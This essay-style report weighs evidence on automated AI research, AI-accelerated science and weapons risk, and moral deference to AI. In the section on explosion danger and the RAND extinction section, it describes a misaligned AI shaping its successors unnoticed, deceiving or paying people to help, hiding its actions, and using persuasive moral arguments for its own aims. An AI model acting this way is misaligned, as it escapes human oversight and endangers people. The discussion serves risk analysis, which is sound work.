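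The same thing can happen inside the software. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process and is then held back by the parts it can't improve. An explosion could still happen if automation spread to the remaining tasks quickly enough, but there is almost no data on which tasks those will be.

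The last friction is training time, which can be three months or more for a leading model. In the 17-month example, the third doubling has to take less than three months, and the ninth about two weeks. Companies could partly get round this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training faster, though it's unclear how much either would help. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be extremely fast if each generation were a large enough improvement on the last.

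### How much AI research AI systems already do

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. As Chan and colleagues note, it also reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from 1% in March. Leading means that Claude completes the work by itself with only high-level human supervision. The second figure is more relevant because code is only part of research, but it is also less reliable because, as Anthropic acknowledges, its own models made the ratings.

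On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a post about its internal use of AI, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern." Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

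According to another OpenAI figure, reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), the company's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday by mid-August. This measures how much the researchers use agents rather than how much work they get out of them, since an agent can spend a whole day on a dead end.

Figures like these are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said that the overall pace of progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger than what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement much lower, at about a fivefold speed-up of researchers' labour. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have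 nearly doubled the pace of progress. I suspect the self-reports are the least reliable part of this calculation. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

### A test with unpublished papers

Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed at which a model trains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without such a number. The study used two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given each paper's central research question. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, time on specialised chips and full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public yet. The researchers who had written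 the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were rejected. One, about the "personas" that language models adopt, scored 2 out of 6. The other, about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data, scored 1. The reviewers complained of badly chosen experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing that was very hard to follow.

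However, the agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Human help during the runs was limited to practical matters, a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly.

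The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the human researchers' initial ones, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems the human authors later complained about. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

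Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the same questions themselves. Newer models might also do better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't due to a quirk of one model. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

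The hardest question is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Progress may depend on people who can tell a promising idea from a bad one, in which case a large part of the loop is still not automated. Or most of it may come from trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score, which agents that are good engineers but poor scientists could speed up a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know which is closer to the truth, and the companies haven't published enough for an outsider to tell.

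### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close the loop is to running away. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep improving faster and faster with no additional people or chips. (They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than what Chan and colleagues mean by it.) An acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

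- the return to research, which resembles r but counts chips as well as labour;
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and this gives about 6.5 for the third number. The second number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

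The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct and came entirely from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

The conclusion depends on the inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Replacing the threefold figure with this one lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be only about 4%, below either threshold. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the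 step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. One sign of this is OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Chan and colleagues accept that the loop hasn't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. That seems plausible to me, although one rough calculation can't establish a trend. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more cautiously concludes that existing evidence is too thin to forecast automated AI research, and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, likewise describes the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood. Much of the missing data is ordinary information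 that companies already have and could publish, such as how they divide their research budgets between salaries, experiments and running AI agents.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

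They disagreed much more about whether this would lead to explosive growth. In 16 interviews, the researcher expressed doubts on technical grounds. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in 5. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues later found much the same difference in their agents.

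Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual and was already under way.

The researchers offered several explanations for the split. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be wrong. Others at the companies pointed out that the academics who believe most deeply in rapid progress often leave to join them. More sceptical participants said that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations could all be true, but none of them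 establishes the value of r.

The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who already found the subject important were probably more likely to accept. The interviews are also a year old, older than most of the companies' figures on automation.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are about different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. If r is below 1, AI systems could take over all AI research and progress would still slow down.

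### What an explosion would add to the danger

Automated AI research would add to the danger mainly by speeding up progress. Carlsmith's estimate for disempowerment allows for people acting after a serious accident, but investigators need time to find out what went wrong, and governments need time to agree on a response. If AI progress were ten times faster, a government that took a year to respond to a dangerous model would by then face models that would have taken ten years to develop at today's pace.

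Speed would also help some activities more than others. AI could design viruses and vaccines equally fast, for example, but people would still have to manufacture and administer the vaccines. A company or country a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a very large advantage in power. And with fewer people involved in the research, a misaligned system could more easily influence the design of its successors without anyone noticing.

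The companies don't claim to have solved this last problem. OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has said that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as systems build their successors, according to The Decoder. Some researchers hope that automated research would make AI safer by speeding up work on alignment, and it might, but only if that work sped up as much as everything else. Alignment is also harder to score than training speed, so I expect agents like those in Kirgis and colleagues' test to be worse at alignment research.

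An intelligence explosion wouldn't by itself show that AI systems had harmful aims or that they could do all of science. Good's ultraintelligent machine might be docile. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely form of near-term acceleration is narrow, with systems improving very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while messier subjects lag behind. An AI company could then have superhuman software engineers and still wait years for the results of a drug trial.

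People could also interrupt the process. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and decisions like these matter a lot if computing power is the bottleneck. But progress doesn't have to explode to be dangerous. Even with r at 0.8, the software in the table becomes 512 times better in seven and a half years. A gradual handover of power needs only systems good enough for people to stop doing the work themselves.

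## Automated science and the means of mass destruction

Bostrom expected much of a superintelligence's power to come from technologies it would invent, including new weapons. Systems well short of superintelligence could have a weaker form of this power. If they speed up research in biology or chemistry, they could bring forward lethal discoveries as well as cures.

Faster science raises the danger if a harmful technology arrives before the defence against it, but people may end up safer than they were if the defence arrives first.

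Nearly all the evidence so far concerns misuse. It has some bearing on direct danger too, because an AI system would face many of the same practical problems as a human attacker, and a few that humans don't have.

### What AI does in a research project

Developing a working technology takes roughly five steps: choosing a question, designing a possible answer, testing it by experiment, checking the results, and producing the technology in useful amounts.

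Choosing the question is still mostly a human job. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in the sciences, Jedlička (2026) writes that the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That may take little of the time, but it includes deciding what to look for. AI agents can also suggest hypotheses, though the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were quick to abandon good ones.

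AI has gone much further with design. For decades biologists worked out the shapes of proteins by slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold, a specialised AI system, now predicts many of those shapes. Newer systems do more of the research, including Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Both are teams of agents that propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals, supervised by human experts. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Many drugs work by attaching to molecules in this way.

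Some laboratories have begun to automate the experiments as well. AI software directs robots that handle the equipment, in what Jedlička calls a hybrid system and others call a self-driving laboratory. This removes people from part of the process, but it doesn't make cells grow any faster.

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is easier to automate from start to finish than experimental science. AI systems now prove theorems and discover algorithms, and a computer can check any proof written in a suitable formal language. Few theorems could be used as weapons, though one that made it possible to break widely used encryption would come close.

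Checking is harder elsewhere. In biology and medicine, a proper check usually means another slow experiment. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues argue in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that AI is moving the bottleneck in science from writing papers to evaluating them. They point to the hundreds of invented references found in more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025.

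AI has probably changed production least. Chan and colleagues accept that even systems with superhuman abilities in every area might not speed up technological development much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and companies must comply with regulations.

So most of the gain is in work done on a computer. Whether that helps attackers or defenders more depends on how much physical work each still has to do.

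### The race between harm and defence

Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years of research away at today's pace. The defence against it needs two years of research and then five years for people to build and distribute it. If both projects start now, the defence is ready after seven years, three years before the dangerous technology arrives.

Now suppose AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't speed up factories or clinics. The dangerous technology arrives after one year and the defence after a little more than five, so people are unprotected for about four years. The dangerous technology now comes first, even though AI sped up research equally for both.

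These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the dangerous technology needs almost no physical work once somebody has designed it. Few technologies are like that. The viruses that Chan and colleagues compare with vaccines come close, because a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

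Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security than in biology. AI that finds a flaw in a program can also help to repair it, and it can do both quickly, although organisations are often slow to install repairs. In both fields, the order in which abilities arrive matters. For example, a model could become very good at biology before its developer has safeguards that reliably stop it from helping an attacker.

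The balance in biology may not be permanent. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, accepts that attack and defence are asymmetric in biology, but calls it conceivable that new technology could shift the balance towards defence. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* quotes the passage in a discussion of "defensive acceleration", which means giving defenders the best AI tools first. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* uses an older name, differential technology development, for steering research so that defensive technologies advance faster than those that make attacks easier. In the invented example, this would mean starting the five years of building early. That is possible for defences that work against many diseases, such as surveillance for new outbreaks, but not for a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen yet.

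Steering is also difficult because the same research can be used to protect people or to harm them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a research proposal to enhance mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. The Los Angeles Times points out that research of this kind can also lead to better vaccines and treatments. The request was attempted misuse if the person who made it meant harm, but that's hard to tell from the request alone.

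A company can refuse requests to its own model, but many of the AI tools that biologists use are specialised programs that anyone can obtain. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked at more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and analysed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 as "red", meaning a high priority for measures to reduce the risk. These programs used to need expert users, but a RAND team has been exploring how AI agents could operate them for people who know less. One of its researchers, Guerra, told Axios that the most easily misused data should go only to legitimate scientists, through tiered access. This would slow some useful research and would not protect data that is already public.

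### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A weapon could kill millions of people and still fall far short of causing human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in 2025, examines whether AI could make such weapons capable of causing extinction.

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they excluded catastrophes that left survivors who could rebuild.

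They examined three routes:

| Route | What AI would have to do | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gain influence over a launch through an official role, deception or unauthorised access | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Obtain, design, produce and spread them, then reach isolated survivors | Cannot be ruled out |
| Heating the climate | Organise the secret manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

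The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if all of them went off, some people would probably survive, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. RAND also judged that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a launch. The Los Angeles Times reports that this could change if governments bring AI models into the chain of decisions.

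Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He also thinks engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. An attacker would find it harder to reach communities that isolated themselves after hearing of the outbreak.

The climate result is the most surprising. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The finding concerns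 what a determined group with a chemical industry could do, and the study does not explain what AI would add, beyond perhaps making the effort easier to organise and hide.

Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things on any of these routes. It would have to have human extinction as its objective, and it would have to control the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade some people to help and hide its actions from everyone else long enough to finish. It would also have to keep running without people to maintain it, since the power stations and data centres it depends on would probably shut down before the last humans died.

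Scientific ability is not on this list. It would help with some items, for instance by producing robots to maintain a data centre, but a system that outperformed every biologist alive could still fail for lack of electricity.

The list also clearly separates misuse from direct danger. RAND concluded that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it, and very few people do. A government that starts a war or releases a disease normally expects its own side to survive, so misuse is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. A misaligned system might have no such reason to spare anyone, but it faces the maintenance problem, which a human attacker can ignore.

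There are good reasons not to treat RAND's result as an upper limit on the danger. The team studied three known threats, while Bostrom's argument is about technologies not yet invented. Chan and colleagues give the example of manufacturing that would assemble products atom by atom. The omission is understandable, because nobody can calculate how lethal an unknown technology would be, but such technologies are the part of the argument that depends most on automated science. RAND itself notes that an attacker could combine methods. A smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster, whatever its cause, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that past natural cataclysms might have wiped people out had they happened today.

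Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues instead that survivors in remote places would be safe from a single attack, but that once people had permanently lost control, an AI system could keep searching for them indefinitely. This is a fair answer to the claim that people are too widely spread to kill, but it assumes that the loss of control has already happened. The hard question is then whether an AI system could take power, rather than whether a biological attack could kill everyone. Permanent loss of control would itself be an existential catastrophe in the sense used here, even if nobody had died.

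### What happened when novices tried it

AI could also make mass killing easier by turning untrained people into competent laboratory workers. This risk is purely one of misuse, and a randomised trial has tested whether AI gives untrained people these skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is a standard tool of gene therapy. They had no teacher or written instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and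 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%. Without AI, five of the 76 did, or 6.6%.

Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

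The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a tenfold effect looks very unlikely for these people and these AI models.

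That is a small effect for models that outscore experts on written tests of virology. Part of the explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made frequent technical errors in the DNA assembly task, and novices often have no way to spot them. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the group that wasn't allowed to use AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

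The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in others, since an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

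The companies' 2026 reports are a different kind of evidence. They give some indication of what a model can design, in the case of Claude's protein binders, and of what people ask for, in the case of the blocked chikungunya request. They don't show whether a novice with a 2026 model could complete the laboratory work.

The companies' safety policies also tend to set one threshold for helping a novice make a known weapon and another for helping experts make a new one. A trial with undergraduates is relevant only to the first. Experts can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills, so AI might help them more than it helped these novices, and a design tool might help them most.

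### How much the practical obstacles protect people

Slow experiments, scarce materials and the need for tacit skill explain why a chatbot that scores well on biology tests hasn't already caused a disaster. These obstacles protect better against some attackers than others.

These obstacles hinder a lone novice, who has to overcome all of them at once, much more than a state, which already has trained staff, laboratories and suppliers. But a state also needs AI less. AI would save it time on most known weapons, but would make a bigger difference if it found something the state's own scientists could not.

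An AI system acting against people's wishes has the opposite problem. It might know as much as the state's scientists but be unable to do the physical work. Humans still carried out the bioweapon attack described in RAND's report, according to the Los Angeles Times. A system could deceive people into helping, or pay them. Salatino and colleagues mention a website called Rent-a-Human, where AI agents can already hire people for tasks they can't do themselves, such as attending a meeting. Hiring a laboratory is very different from hiring someone to attend a meeting, and suppliers and employees who notice something odd can report it. Still, an agent with money might overcome its lack of a body by hiring people with years of practice, so the results for novices in Hong and colleagues' trial are not very reassuring here.

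The obstacles to making these weapons are also likely to shrink for unrelated reasons. Drug companies want faster experiments, and each improvement in self-driving laboratories reduces the need for skilled lab workers. These improvements also help defenders by speeding up vaccine research. But some of today's protection comes from the difficulty of lab work, which many scientists are trying to reduce.

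AI could also be used to strengthen defences against these weapons. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve weapon detection and crisis response, but also to make more sophisticated weapons possible for states and other groups. They list questions for research but do not estimate which effect will be larger.

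### Science that people no longer understand

Salatino and colleagues worry about a danger that doesn't involve weapons, which is that AI will succeed at science and people will stop understanding it. They think researchers are turning from creators into curators, who choose among results that AI has produced and take responsibility for them without having done the thinking. They say they exaggerated the risks on purpose, to show how bad things could get.

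They imagine a cure for cancer that passes every test in animals and people, though nobody can explain why it works. Most patients would take it. Doctors already prescribe modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, without fully understanding how it works. A good trial can show that a treatment works even if its mechanism is unknown.

Scientists need expertise to deal with errors and to judge results that no trial can settle. Students learn to recognise errors partly by doing slow, basic work themselves, which is the work AI takes over first. Reviewers are already handing some of their work to AI. An analysis cited by Salatino and colleagues suggests that AI may have written 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. If AI systems write the papers and the reviews, and later systems train on both, a mistake could pass through the whole process without being seen by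 anyone who knows enough to object.

There is little evidence yet that scientists are losing their skills, and Salatino and colleagues mostly offer examples and questions. Nobody has ever understood all of science, either. Chemists take the physics on trust, as patients do with nearly everything. But at present a chemist can usually find a physicist who understands the relevant part and has no stake in the chemist's result. If only AI systems understood the science, people would have to ask an AI system whether AI's work was sound.

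This would also weaken the defences against harmful technology, because people need to see where research might lead to decide which data to restrict or which line of research to stop. Human scientific skill matters for the handover of power too, since a society can take scientific decisions back from machines only if some of its members can still do science. But a laboratory that preserves this skill by letting its students spend a year on something an AI system could finish in a week will publish less than its rivals and have a harder time getting its next grant.

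## Could AI settle moral questions, and should people defer to it?

No experiment can confirm a moral judgement the way a trial can confirm that a drug works. If an AI system concluded that eating animals is wrong, people would have to judge its reasons themselves or take its word for it. Taking its word would be moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because of who or what made it, without judging the matter oneself.

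### From better reasoning to deference

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking takes one paragraph and has three steps:

1. Some moral questions have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence.
2. A superintelligence would reason and weigh evidence better than people do.
3. So it would answer those questions more accurately.

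It doesn't follow that people should defer to the superintelligence. They would also need to know that it is the better judge and that it accurately reports its conclusions. And getting the right answer would have to matter more than making the decision themselves. A chess program would choose better moves than a beginner, but a beginner who lets it choose every move is no longer playing chess. People disagree about how much else in life depends on making one's own choices in this way.

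Each step of the argument also has critics. Some philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in the 1970s that all moral claims are false because nothing in the world could make them true. If he was right, there would be no moral facts for a superintelligence to know better than people do. Bostrom allows for this by limiting his claim to questions that have correct answers, which protects the argument but might mean it applies to very few questions.

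One reply is that a lot of moral disagreement is about ordinary facts. Two people who argue about prison sentences may both want fewer victims and disagree only about whether long sentences deter crime. An AI system that settled the deterrence question would narrow their dispute even if there are no moral facts, but it wouldn't settle whether a murderer deserves to suffer.

The next objection is that skill at moral argument is different from good judgement. A clever lawyer can build a case for either side, and people don't usually go to the cleverest person they know for advice about a marriage. Moral judgement is also hard to test because there is no agreed list of right answers, so researchers mostly measure other things, such as how closely a model agrees with people.

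Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models thousands of invented dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The human comparison came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from around the world. Takemoto measured how much nine factors, such as the victims' ages, influenced each model's choices, and then calculated the distance D between the model's pattern and the average human one. It shrank as the number of parameters S (the adjustable values inside a model) grew:

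D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only half of the variation between models.

Agreement with the average person is also a strange test for a system that is supposed to reason better than people. In many countries, a model that matched average opinion in 1750 would have accepted slavery. A system with real moral insight would presumably disagree with most people about something and score lower as a result.

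Researchers have also asked people which moral answers they find better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. These ratings show that current models write moral advice that people admire, but they are weaker evidence of good judgement because the raters didn't face the consequences of following the advice.

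Deferring to an AI on a moral question may be a problem even when its answer is correct. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that moral understanding includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out similar cases alone. Someone who accepts on a chatbot's word that they shouldn't lie to a dying friend may not know what to say to a frightened child. But people regularly defer to each other on moral matters, often sensibly. A man who knows he is too angry to be fair may ask his sister what he owes his ex-wife. When a decision mainly affects someone else, getting it right may matter more than understanding why it is right.

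The last objection is that a system can know what is right without acting on it. People do this whenever they tell a lie they know to be wrong, and many AI researchers think that intelligence and goals are independent in machines too. The objection also applies to a system that only gives advice. If it has aims of its own and can tell which moral arguments people find convincing, it can use those arguments to advance them. People could partly protect themselves by consulting several systems from different developers, though systems that learned from largely the same text may share the same mistakes.

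### What people would want on reflection

Bostrom also suggests a way to use a superintelligence without first agreeing on what is right. People who are unsure how to value an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would value it if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence.

Yudkowsky developed a similar idea in 2004 called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act only where those wishes broadly agreed. Bostrom later used the term indirect normativity for the general approach, in which designers specify a procedure for finding the right values instead of the values themselves.

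If well-meaning designers had built a superintelligence in 1750 and given it a list of their own values, it might have enforced slavery forever. It might instead have abolished slavery within a year if they had told it to find out what people would want after learning what slavery was like and thinking it through. This second approach also avoids Mackie's objection, at least partly, because it depends on facts about people rather than moral facts.

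The first difficulty is deciding whose wishes count. Bostrom thinks that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits, but he leaves open how to divide them. People's wishes might also never converge, however long they reflected, which would leave the system with little to act on. Or their conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, so that the same person could end up a pacifist or a soldier.

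The result would also be very hard to check, because people who could do all that reflection themselves wouldn't need a machine to do it for them. And an estimate of what someone would want isn't consent. A smoker might well want to quit after long reflection, but that doesn't give anybody permission to take away her cigarettes. The idea is therefore much safer as a source of advice than as an instruction to act. A smoker who is told that her wiser self would quit can still ask why, and can decide that the machine is wrong about her.

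### How readily people follow moral advice

Experiments suggest that people follow moral advice from a chatbot quite readily, even when it gives no reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Most people normally say no. Before answering, each participant read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Only some versions included an argument. Half named ChatGPT as the source, and the rest named only "a moral advisor".

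The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points in every row. Neither adding reasons nor naming ChatGPT made a detectable difference. Participants did find advice with reasons more plausible, and they gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the supposedly human moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6), but neither opinion seems to have affected what they did. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a horrible choice welcome any way out of it and justify it afterwards. In support of this, participants who followed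 ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than others rated the same words from the moral advisor.

This was a five-minute online task about an imaginary trolley, and people may be more careful with decisions in their own lives. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many people each piece of advice swayed. By May 2023, when the experiment took place, ChatGPT already identified the trolley problem and refused to take sides. But a chatbot can refuse this way only when it detects that a problem is moral, and everyday dilemmas rarely resemble such a well-known example.

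A longer experiment tested whether the influence lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

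In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so it is acceptable under one of the two theories but not the other. In the other half, the benefit is too small to outweigh the harm, so the act is unacceptable under both. By comparing answers to the two sets, Lyu and colleagues could score each person separately on attachment to rules and attachment to good outcomes.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in attachment to outcomes. A gap of 0.90 means the average person in one group scored higher than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this a slight decay, though the first gap shrank by about 40%. Still, more than half of a large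 effect lasted two weeks after a single session. Part of the lasting effect may be memory, since people were judging the same dilemmas they had discussed.

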